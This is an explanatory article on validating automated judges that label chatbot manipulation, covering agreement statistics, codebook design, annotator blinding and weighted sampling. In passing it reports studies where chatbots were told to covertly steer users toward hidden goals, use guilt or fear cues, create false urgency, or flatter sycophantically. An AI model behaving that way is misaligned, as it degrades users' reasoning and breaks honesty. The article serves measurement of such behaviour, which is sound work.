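# Validating automated labels of manipulation with human annotators

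## What a judge's label of manipulation claims, and how agreement is measured

An automated label of manipulation records that a language model classified a chatbot's reply, or a whole conversation, as manipulating the user. Researchers call this model a judge, and they validate it by comparing its labels with those of human annotators, who read the same material and apply the same written rules. The codebook contains these rules, with their definitions, examples and instructions for hard cases. An item is a reply or whole conversation that receives one label.

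Researchers use judges mainly because there is too much for people to read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran judges over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from about a week of December 2025, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This category is broader than manipulation. A person reading one conversation a minute would need 25,000 hours and would find nothing serious in nearly all of them. The judge found the most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, in 0.076% of conversations, or fewer than one in a thousand. Using a judge also helped protect privacy, because the researchers could report patterns without opening users' chats unless they had permission.

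### Persuasion, manipulation and what a transcript can show

An annotator can usually recognise an insult or a refusal from the words alone. Manipulation is harder to recognise because the same words can be manipulative or not, depending on the facts. "This price ends tonight" is useful information if the price does end tonight and a pressure tactic if it doesn't. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues and found that the manipulative ones had much the same emotional tone as the rest, with joy and anger the most common emotions in both. The two kinds also overlapped heavily when the researchers plotted them by similarity of meaning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the same difficulty with chatbot replies, where manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt "lack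 precise linguistic markers".

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful starting definitions for what an annotator claims by applying the label. It uses "persuasion" for any output likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues keep this distinction and emphasize the target's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses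 or weakens that scrutiny.

The definitions differ on intent, which matters for labelling transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing someone's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. An annotator with only the transcript usually cannot see that objective either. The 2024 definition of manipulative output instead depends on what the output is *likely* to do, which seems more workable for labelling. However, it means that a chatbot with no goal can be labelled manipulative for merely winning a user's agreement through flattery.

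Even setting intent aside, manipulation is hard to label because it depends on the context and the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a sound argument can become manipulative when it uses jargon the listener cannot follow, so the same paragraph could deserve different labels with different users. Annotators also cannot treat every appeal to emotion as manipulation, because El-Sayed and colleagues count relevant feelings as part of good reasoning. They concede that the line between rational and manipulative persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

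A manipulative act, meaning what the chatbot wrote, is also different from a manipulative effect, meaning a change in what the user believes or does. The effect mostly happens outside the transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the "potential" for distortion. They found some visible effects, such as users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. They treat their rate of such cases as a lower bound, since a user who comes to harm may never return to mention it.

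Measuring the effect of manipulation on people properly takes an experiment, and experiments suggest that a model's use of manipulative cues is a poor predictor of that effect. Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss public policy with a model that was secretly arguing for one side. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, a judge found cues in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Both versions swayed participants more than static information cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, though the researchers did not correct those correlations for multiple comparisons. A judge's label on a transcript is therefore a claim about what the model did, and a count of such labels does not measure how many users changed their minds.

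### Three questions for a validation

To trust a judge's labels, a researcher needs answers to three questions:

- Do the annotators agree with one another? If they don't, the judge has no stable target to match.
- Does the judge agree with the annotators?
- Does the judge's label depend on things that should not matter, such as the wording of its instructions or the length of a reply? A judge can match annotators on a test set and still fail here.

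The statistics below measure agreement among annotators and between annotators and the judge. Answering the third question requires experiments in which the researcher changes something that should not affect the label and counts how many labels change.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each read the same 100 conversations. Each flags four as manipulative, and they have one flag in common.

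| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A does not flag | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two gave the same label: 1 + 93 out of 100, or 94%. That sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged four conversations at random would also agree on most of them, simply because both leave nearly everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

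$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator flags. Both annotators would flag an item by chance with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and both would leave it unflagged with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so $p_e$ = 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0168 / 0.0768, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

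Two related statistics cover cases that Cohen's kappa cannot. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators per item. It takes the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item, averages that over all items, and corrects for chance using the pooled share of each label. It suits a project like *MentalManip*, where 17 students did the labelling and three of them read each dialogue. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also count a disagreement between "none" and "severe" as worse than one between "none" and "mild", which helps when the label is a scale. On the 100 conversations above, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are also both 0.22.

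### Why rare labels pull kappa down

In the example, chance agreement accounts for 92 of the 100 points. Kappa is the share of the remaining points, fewer than 8, that the annotators achieve, and six disagreements remove most of them. The table shows how much the results then depend on very few conversations. Each annotator still flags four, and only the number of shared flags changes. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both annotators.

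| Shared flags | Percent agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One more shared flag raises kappa by about 0.26. When the label is this rare, kappa nearly equals positive agreement, so in practice it measures whether annotators flag the same conversations.

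*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in real data from two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but almost all of those were graded "fit", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between the two grades, agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

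Annotators can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this a paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains it in terms of how reliably each evaluator classifies each kind of case. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the others, making their mistakes independently. If half of the conversations are manipulative, they agree on 79% of items and kappa is 0.58. If 2% are manipulative, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.18. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, and only the prevalence, the share of items in the population that truly carry the label, differs.

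The low figure may be a defect of kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports Gwet's view that the observed shares of each label are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Several adjusted statistics are meant to remove the effect of these shares. The simplest, the prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus 1. For labels of manipulation, these adjustments can do more harm than good. If two annotators each flag three conversations out of 100 but never flag the same one, they agree on 94% of items. The adjusted kappa is then 0.88, while ordinary kappa is −0.03. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a comparable case, in which all the agreement falls on one label. Kappa is negative there, while two alternatives, the AC1-index and the B-statistic, stay close to the raw percentage.

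A low kappa on a rare label is best read as a valid warning about the flags but a misleading measure of the annotators' skill. In the 2% population above, about three quarters of each annotator's flags are mistakes. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting the other indices beside kappa instead of replacing it. Positive agreement and the raw counts are the most useful additions here. Kowalska and colleagues also warn against comparing kappas between studies with different prevalence. For example, about 70% of the dialogues in *MentalManip* are manipulative, because its makers filtered the film scripts for likely cases, so its kappa of 0.596 does not predict how well annotators would agree on ordinary chatbot traffic.

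Wang and colleagues call that 0.596 "moderate", a term from Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, Landis and Koch said their divisions were arbitrary. McHugh, writing with clinical laboratories in mind, proposed a stricter scale. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* gives its range for weak agreement as 0.40 to 0.59 and starts moderate at 0.60. So 0.596 is near the top of moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but on the border between weak and moderate on McHugh's. Because these terms are conventions, the number should always be reported with them.

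### Scoring a judge against people

Kappa stays the same if the two raters are swapped, which suits a comparison between two annotators. A judge needs a score that separates missed cases from false alarms, because the two errors have different consequences. Researchers therefore fix a reference label for each item, usually by combining several annotators' labels, and count the judge's errors against it. If annotators find 20 manipulative conversations in 1,000, and a judge flags 16 of those and 49 of the other 980, the judge has missed 4 cases and raised 49 false alarms.

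| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are truly positive | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Recall | Share of true positives that the judge flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives that the judge leaves unflagged | 931 / 980 = 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive | 16 / 65 = 25% |

The judge's accuracy, meaning its percent agreement with the reference label, is 94.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98% but a recall of zero. Precision, much like kappa, falls as manipulation becomes rarer. With the same recall and specificity, this judge would reach a precision of 94% if half the conversations were manipulative. Precision was also low when Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to search film scripts. They checked 1,378 dialogues that the model had flagged and judged only 464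 (34%) to be manipulative. The model is now old, so this figure doesn't show how precise current judges are.

Looser measures of agreement can make a poor judge look accurate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their judge's ratings fell within one level of the human label on a four-level severity scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A judge that rated every item "mild" would meet that standard on all but the severe items.

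All of these scores treat the reference label as the truth, which is a questionable assumption for manipulation. Smith and colleagues had two of their own team label manipulation in 100 chatbot replies. The two annotators' kappas with each other ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, while a language model given the same task reached only 0.010 to 0.106 with them. Disagreement between the annotators limits how well any judge could score, but it does not explain why this judge barely beat chance, since a third person of similar skill would presumably have agreed with the first two about as well as they agreed with each other. Researchers call the annotators' agreement with each other the human ceiling, and the "alternative annotator test" uses a similar comparison to formally check whether a judge could replace one of the annotators. Smith and colleagues stopped using the judge. Because they had built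 the manipulative chatbot themselves, they could make it choose its tactic before writing each reply and use that plan as the label, which is not possible for researchers studying a chatbot that someone else runs.

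## Writing the codebook and choosing the annotators

Agreement among the human annotators limits how high a judge can score, so a validation depends heavily on decisions that researchers make before they run the judge. They need to write rules that lead two people working separately to the same labels, and then check that the rules do this. Published studies differ on most of these decisions, and a reader cannot interpret their agreement figures without knowing how the researchers collected the labels.

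### One reply or the whole conversation

The codebook has to specify whether an item is a single reply or a whole conversation. Labels on single replies show where manipulation occurs and how often. Labels on whole conversations can capture influence that builds up slowly. For example, a chatbot might praise a user's judgment in its second reply and recommend an expensive product in its eighth, and neither reply would look manipulative alone.

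A researcher who wants to measure how often conversations are manipulative should ask annotators about whole conversations. If annotators instead label each reply, and a conversation counts as manipulative when any reply in it does, false flags accumulate. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and makes these mistakes independently. A harmless conversation with ten replies then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one flag.

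In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions the chatbot was secretly pursuing a goal of its own, such as selling something. To check that the chatbot behaved as instructed, two trained annotators named the tactic in 98 single turns and rated 17 whole conversations for manipulation. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study of chatbot safety, annotators judged only the chatbot's last reply but could see the earlier turns. This seems the best default for labelling replies, because annotators get the context without seeing the user's later reaction, which could bias their judgment.

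### Yes or no, a scale, or a named tactic

Wang and colleagues asked annotators whether a film dialogue contained manipulation, and asked for the technique only if they said yes. Annotators could pick up to three of 11 techniques, and a technique went into the reference label if at least two of the three annotators chose it. Naming the technique proved hard, and in 664 (24%) of the 2,818 dialogues that a majority called manipulative, no two annotators chose the same one.

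Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) found similar trouble with tactics in *SELF-PERCEPT*. Five trained students labelled each of 220 group dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, with a kappa of 0.429. This is lower than the 0.596 in *MentalManip*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues calculated theirs on a yes/no label, while Khanna and colleagues used 12 labels (11 tactics and "not manipulative"). The students had the most trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. On average, fewer than two of the five agreed on these labels, compared with about three for dialogues without manipulation. Each tactic had only about ten dialogues, so the ranking is rough. Khanna and colleagues gave each dialogue whichever label got the most votes, so "denial" could become the reference label with only two of the five votes.

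Annotators can also apply a definition consistently when it captures the wrong thing, so agreement on a tactic doesn't show that the tactic belongs in the codebook. Both teams define "persuasion or seduction" as using "charm, emotional appeal, or logical reasoning" to lower someone's defences. Under the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, sound reasoning is the opposite of manipulation. The students still agreed more on this tactic than on most others.

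Yes/no labels have a different weakness, because annotators who see the same behaviour may draw the line in different places. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) ran 24 creative-writing chats with a Gemini model and marked whether each of five unwanted behaviours was present. Their kappa was 0.63 for tone policing (softening the emotional tone of the writing) and 0.11 for sycophancy. Sycophancy's kappa was low partly because a majority marked it in 22 of the 24 chats, and a nearly universal label lowers kappa just as a rare one does. But the definition also required the model to agree or praise "excessively", and the three authors had no guidance on how much was excessive. They suggest using graded scales in future.

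A scale helps if annotators rank the cases alike and differ only over the cut-off for calling a case manipulative. Shen and colleagues' annotators rated manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave identical ratings to only 6 of the 17 conversations, yet alpha was 0.61. When they rated how personalised the chatbot's replies were, they also gave identical ratings to 6 of the 17, but alpha was 0.46. Alpha on an ordered scale counts small disagreements less than large ones, so the mismatched manipulation ratings must have been closer together, relative to the overall spread. But a researcher who uses a scale and wants to report how many conversations were manipulative must still choose a cut-off, which will affect the prevalence.

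| Study | Annotators | Label and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 trained students per item | Manipulation, yes or no; 4,000 film dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 5 trained students per item | 11 tactics or none; 220 reality-show dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 trained annotators | Manipulation, 1 to 5; 17 chatbot conversations | Alpha 0.61 |
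| Shen and colleagues | 2 trained annotators | Named tactic; 98 chatbot turns | Alpha 0.47 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 authors | Tone policing, yes or no; 24 chats | Fleiss' kappa 0.63 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 authors | Sycophancy, yes or no; 24 chats | Fleiss' kappa 0.11 |

For most validations, it is sensible to ask annotators first whether an item is manipulative, and then to ask about tactic and severity only for the items they mark "yes". The yes/no labels give the prevalence, so weak agreement on tactics does not affect that estimate.

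### Wording the rules

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, studied websites, but their codebook adapts well to conversations. Their annotators looked for designs that obstruct or mislead people who ask data brokers for the personal information held on them. They first asked whether the site violated a user's reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity. If it did, they chose a label based on the mechanism that got in the user's way. They did not label a site for friction alone. For each label, they also recorded the exact text or interface element and their reasoning.

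For chatbots, an entry on false urgency could follow the same pattern:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | The chatbot presses the user to act soon by claiming a deadline or shortage that nothing in the conversation supports. |
| Flag | A user asks whether to start investing. The chatbot replies that the chance to get in early is disappearing and suggests opening an account today. |
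| Do not flag | The user mentions that enrolment closes on Friday, and the chatbot reminds them of the date. |
| Cannot decide | The chatbot states a specific deadline that the annotator has no way to check. |
| Evidence | Copy the sentence that creates the pressure. |

A "cannot decide" option helps distinguish disagreements caused by missing facts from those caused by an unclear rule. Without it, two annotators who don't know whether a deadline is real will guess, and any disagreement will look like a problem with the definition. Aroyo and colleagues offered an "unsure" option, and about 6% of their annotators' overall ratings came out as unsure. Annotators also need counter-examples. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study reported that annotators who see too few harmless dialogues risk overestimating manipulation.

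The judge should receive the same definitions and examples as the annotators. In Shen and colleagues' study, the judge's instructions mirrored the annotators'. If the instructions differ, the researcher cannot tell whether a low score is due to a poor judge or to that difference.

### What annotators see and what researchers hide

The annotators and the judge also need to read the same text. Wang and colleagues reasonably softened profanity in their film dialogues to spare the annotators, but milder wording could make a threat look less threatening. A judge that reads the original would be labelling a different item.

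Annotators should not see the judge's label, because it may sway them on close calls. Suppose an annotator working alone would agree with the judge on 80% of items. If the annotator can see the judge's label and adopts it on half of the remaining 20%, measured agreement rises to 90% although the judge is no better. Evidence on the size of this effect for manipulation is hard to find, but hiding the label takes almost no effort.

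Annotators can also infer the model's labels if they know that it flagged every conversation in a batch. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged all the dialogues they were checking and still rejected two thirds, so people don't always defer to the model. They might defer more to a newer model with a better reputation. Mixing in unflagged conversations in random order keeps annotators from inferring the labels this way.

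Annotators should also not be told which chatbot they are reading, since they may have opinions about the company behind it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had psychiatrists score 360 replies from four models to simulated mental-health messages without telling them which model wrote which. In ordinary transcripts the researcher must also remove names, because chatbots often mention their own. Wang and colleagues replaced the speakers' names with neutral ones, but their annotators still recognised some dialogue from well-known films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley* and may have drawn on what they knew of the plot. Annotators could similarly recognise a model by its writing style. Asking them at the end to guess which model they were reading would show how well the blinding worked.

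In an experiment, annotators should not know which chatbot was instructed to manipulate. Li and colleagues did not blind their annotators in this way. The three authors ran the chats themselves, typed the messages designed to provoke each behaviour, and then judged whether it had appeared.

### Training and calibration

Wang and colleagues trained their students in tutorials and monitored their work. Khanna and colleagues added a reference manual and recommended no more than 20 dialogues a day. The limit seems wise, because Wang and colleagues' annotators, who often worked in long sessions, reported becoming so sensitive to cues that they saw manipulation more readily. Random ordering keeps this drift from falling mainly on one model or condition, though it does not prevent the drift itself.

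Researchers can't rely on annotators to notice which of their labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each label and found no significant relationship between an annotator's average confidence and how often that annotator agreed with others (correlation −0.21, 17 annotators). The students who annotated for Khanna and colleagues named feigned innocence among the easier tactics to identify, although they agreed on it least. They called anger particularly hard to detect in text, but agreed on it most. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement separately for each label before deciding which rules to revise.

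Annotators usually improve agreement through a calibration round, in which they label a batch independently, compare results and discuss the differences. Sun and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.52 on 20 websites and discussed their disagreements. They then reached 0.74 on 20 new websites, so they weren't just remembering the agreed answers.

This rise could mean that the discussion produced a clearer rule, or that the two annotators learned each other's habits, for example that one of them always counts a missing email address as an obstacle. Some of it could also be luck, since 20 websites is a small batch and the second batch may have been easier. The figures cannot separate these explanations because the same two people did both rounds. To separate them, a third annotator who missed the discussion could label the second batch using only the revised codebook. If their kappa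 with the original pair is near 0.74, the improvement comes from the written rule. If it is near 0.52, much of the improvement probably comes from an understanding the pair share but did not write down.

The distinction matters more when the annotators' labels will be used to test a judge, because the judge has only the written rule. If annotators settle a hard case in conversation and never write down the decision, the judge will be marked wrong for not applying a rule that was missing from its instructions. After each discussion, researchers should add the decision to the codebook with an example, then measure agreement on new items. They should keep the discussed items out of the final test, since the codebook now contains the answers to them.

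Sun and colleagues resolved the disagreements on the first 40 websites by discussion, and one of the two annotators then labelled the other 60 alone. This saves time, but most of the reference labels then depend on one person's reading. It would have been safer for the other annotator to label a random sample of the 60 without seeing the existing labels.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Jafari and colleagues' study shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement. Its three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then scored every reply on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and severity of potential harm. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and Jafari and colleagues treat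 anything under 0.40 as poor. Eight scales may also have been too many. Scores for the severity of harm and for its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists were in effect making the same judgment on both scales.

Experts can also agree among themselves but differ from non-experts. Aroyo and colleagues collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each one and five others verified the label. A crowd of 123 people in the United States then rated all 350. The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of conversations. The expert called 30% unsafe that the crowd called safe, and the reverse was true for 4%. A judge that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on about a third of these conversations by the crowd's standard.

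The choice of annotators depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means that a reply broke a written rule, trained students or research staff are a reasonable default, because they can spend time learning the rule. Some items also need specialist knowledge. For example, whether a chatbot has exaggerated a drug's side effects to frighten someone is partly a medical question, which an expert can answer for the annotators without labelling every item. If the label means that ordinary users would feel manipulated, then ordinary users should do the labelling, and there should be enough of them to represent that population. Researchers who annotate their own data, as Li and colleagues did, are cheap and know the definitions well, but the results they hope for may bias their labels.

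Crowd workers need quality checks. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 workers for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither criterion penalises disagreement with the majority. A filter that did would raise the agreement figure simply by removing the people who disagreed.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

When annotators' labels differ, the most common way to settle on a reference label is a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter version of their dataset, keeping only the 2,915 of 4,000 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. The share of manipulative dialogues barely changed (69% instead of 70%), but the stricter version is an easier test for a judge because it leaves out the dialogues that people found hard. A third method is for annotators to discuss their disagreements. This exposes careless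 mistakes, though the more senior or stubborn annotator may win for the wrong reasons. Researchers who use discussion should still save the original labels and calculate agreement from those.

All these methods assume that an item has a correct label that individuals sometimes miss. When this is true, voting works well. If each annotator has a 5% chance of slipping, a majority of three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if 35% of all suitable annotators would sincerely call a reply manipulative, three people drawn at random will produce a "manipulative" majority about 28% of the time. The reference label for that reply then depends on which annotators were drawn, and so does whether the judge is marked correct.

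Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' disagreements were sincere. On a scale for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limitations, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while another's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores would misrepresent both views. Disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, including suicide and hallucinations, although the gap was modest (suicide differed from ADHD by 0.14 points on a five-point scale).

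They conclude that better measurement would not resolve such differences, but the interviews suggest that it might resolve some of them. A codebook could have included the question "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", and the two psychiatrists would presumably have given the same answer almost every time, though they would still disagree about whether the reminder matters. A written rule can therefore produce agreement about what a reply contains without settling the dispute over values. Agreement about content is what matters for validating a judge, provided that the researcher reports the result as the rate at which replies broke the rule, not as what people in general consider manipulative.

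Other researchers have tried to trace sincere differences to annotators' backgrounds. Aroyo and colleagues recruited their crowd to balance age and ethnic groups, and found that agreement within groups differed, though not all demographic traits mattered equally. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety labels for AI-generated images, women and non-White annotators gave higher harm scores. But in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a reanalysis of several datasets, the 350 conversations from *DICES* had the weakest demographic signal. Alpha on them was only 0.241, so annotators disagreed a great deal, but their demographic groups apparently did little to predict how. Recruiting a balanced group is still worthwhile if the labels are supposed to represent the public, but it would be a mistake to assume that balance accounts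 for the disagreement.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from error, poor task design and bad items. A simple check is to have annotators relabel some items a few weeks later. Most of the disagreement is noise if annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, but not if they are consistent with themselves and differ from others in a steady direction. Jafari and colleagues' data has the second pattern, with one psychiatrist scoring higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%.

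Whichever view a researcher takes, it is good practice to store and publish every annotator's label, because others can still calculate a majority from the individual labels but can't recover them if only the majority is published.

### When agreement stays low

There is no settled threshold for adequate agreement between annotators on manipulation. Jafari and colleagues apply Krippendorff's convention that no conclusions should be drawn from data with an alpha below 0.67. Shen and colleagues' figures for manipulation and tactics both fall below that, and so would the other studies' kappas for manipulation if held to the same standard. Applying the convention strictly would rule out nearly all published labels of manipulation, but ignoring it would mean scoring judges against labels that may be largely arbitrary. It is better to find out why annotators disagree, because the remedy depends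 on the cause.

If the annotators' written reasons show that they read a word differently, the researcher should rewrite the rule. For example, "excessive" praise could become "praises the idea without mentioning a risk that the model raises elsewhere or that most adults would know". In one of the sycophancy prompts in Li and colleagues' study, a user proposes brushing their teeth with soda and asks whether that is creative. Annotators could apply the new wording to a response without deciding how much enthusiasm is too much.

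If annotators agree on parts of a label but not on the whole, the researcher should split it. Shen and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether the chatbot pursued its hidden goal but 0.61 on how manipulative it was, probably because the narrower question gives people something specific to look for. Merging labels can also help. Khanna and colleagues' students sometimes confused intimidation with rationalization, since a veiled threat can look like an attempt to justify something. If a study doesn't need to tell such tactics apart, the researcher can ask annotators about both under one label and check whether agreement improves.

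If annotators understand the rule, apply it consistently and still differ, rewriting it further will only hide the difference. The researcher should report the distribution, for example that three of five annotators flagged a reply, and compare the judge with that share instead of a forced yes or no. The study will then have to give its headline figure as a range, such as "2% of conversations by majority vote, and 6% if one annotator's flag is enough". For some tactics it may be better to drop the label and report only whether manipulation was present.

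After changes of this kind, researchers need to measure agreement again on new conversations, because a codebook revised until five people agree on the same 50 conversations may not fit others. Jafari and colleagues also found that disagreement varied with the model that wrote the replies. On the scale for stating limitations, it was highest for GPT-5. Agreement on one chatbot's conversations therefore does not necessarily carry over to another's, and a team that extends its labels to a new model should have people label some of that model's conversations too.

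## Choosing the conversations to be labelled

Once annotators can apply the codebook consistently, the researcher chooses which conversations they will read. That choice determines what the agreement figures measure. Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues was 95% accurate on one set of chatbot replies and 57% accurate on another, and neither figure measures its accuracy on ordinary traffic.

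The researcher should start by defining the population, meaning all the items that the judge will eventually label, such as one chatbot's conversations from a particular week. There are four common ways to choose test items:

| Design | How the researcher chooses items | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Gives every item in the population the same chance of selection | Prevalence, precision, recall and specificity in the population | Contains few positives when manipulation is rare |
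| Sample stratified by the judge's label | Draws at random from the flagged items and, separately, from the unflagged ones | Precision directly; prevalence, recall and specificity after weighting | Recall is badly wrong without the weights |
| Clear-case set | Picks obvious examples of manipulation and of harmless replies | Whether the judge can apply the definition at all | Leaves out the cases the judge is most likely to get wrong |
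| Challenge set | Picks hard or borderline examples | Which kinds of case the judge gets wrong, and which of two judges handles them better | Does not estimate any rate in the population |

### Random samples and stratified samples

A random sample is the simplest to interpret, because any measure calculated on it estimates the same measure in the population. The researcher needs to sample the same unit that annotators label. If they label whole conversations, picking random replies would over-represent long conversations, since one with 40 replies has 20 times as many chances of selection as one with two.

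A random sample can miss rare cases. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain no severe case about 80% of the time, in which case the researcher could not measure recall.

Researchers can get more manipulative conversations in their sample by stratifying on the judge's label, which means drawing separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 conversations, and annotators read 150 flagged and 150 unflagged ones. They label 90 of the flagged conversations and 3 of the unflagged ones as manipulative.

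| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the population | 300 | 9,700 |
| Conversations that annotators read | 150 | 150 |
| Manipulative conversations found | 90 | 3 |
| Conversations that each one read stands for | 2 | 64.7 |
| Estimated manipulative conversations in the population | 180 | 194 |

Within the sample, the judge caught 90 of the 93 manipulative conversations, so recall looks like 97%. But annotators read half of the flagged conversations and only about 1 in 65 of the unflagged ones, so the judge's misses had far less chance of appearing in the sample. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies the share of positives in each group by the size of that group:

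$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_f\,p_f}{N_f\,p_f + N_u\,p_u} = \frac{300 \times 0.60}{300 \times 0.60 + 9{,}700 \times 0.02} = \frac{180}{374} \approx 48\%$$

Here $N_f$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations in the population, and $p_f$ and $p_u$ are the shares that annotators found manipulative in each. The judge misses more than half of the manipulative conversations. Weighting changes most of the other measures too:

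| Measure | Within the 300 labelled conversations | Weighted to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 97% | 48% |
| Specificity | 71% | 98.8% |
| Prevalence | 31% | 3.7% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Only precision stays the same, because it depends on the flagged conversations alone.

The same method works for any way of dividing up the population, provided the researcher records each item's chance of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a check on a system that removes racial information from documents used in charging decisions. The researchers selected each of 2,081 short documents with a probability of about 0.038 and each of 2,798 long ones with a probability of about 0.007. Each short document in the sample therefore represented about 26 documents, and each long one about 140. The researchers accounted for these probabilities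 in their final estimates.

Unweighted figures are also worth reporting. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of automatic meeting summaries, a judge marked about 79% of the summaries' facts as supported by the meeting, so an annotator who always answered "supported" would have agreed with the judge on about 79% of a random sample. The researchers sampled evenly across the judge's labels, which cut that figure to about 50%. They also stated that their results do not estimate agreement on the full test set, and a validation of manipulation labels with the same design should include a similar warning.

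### When recall depends on three conversations

The 48% recall estimate is very uncertain because the estimate of how many conversations the judge missed is based on only 3 positives in 150. The 95% confidence interval for that 2% share runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. In a group of 9,700, that is between about 40 and 556 missed conversations, so recall could be anywhere from 82% to 24%. The precision estimate is much more certain, at 60% plus or minus 8 percentage points.

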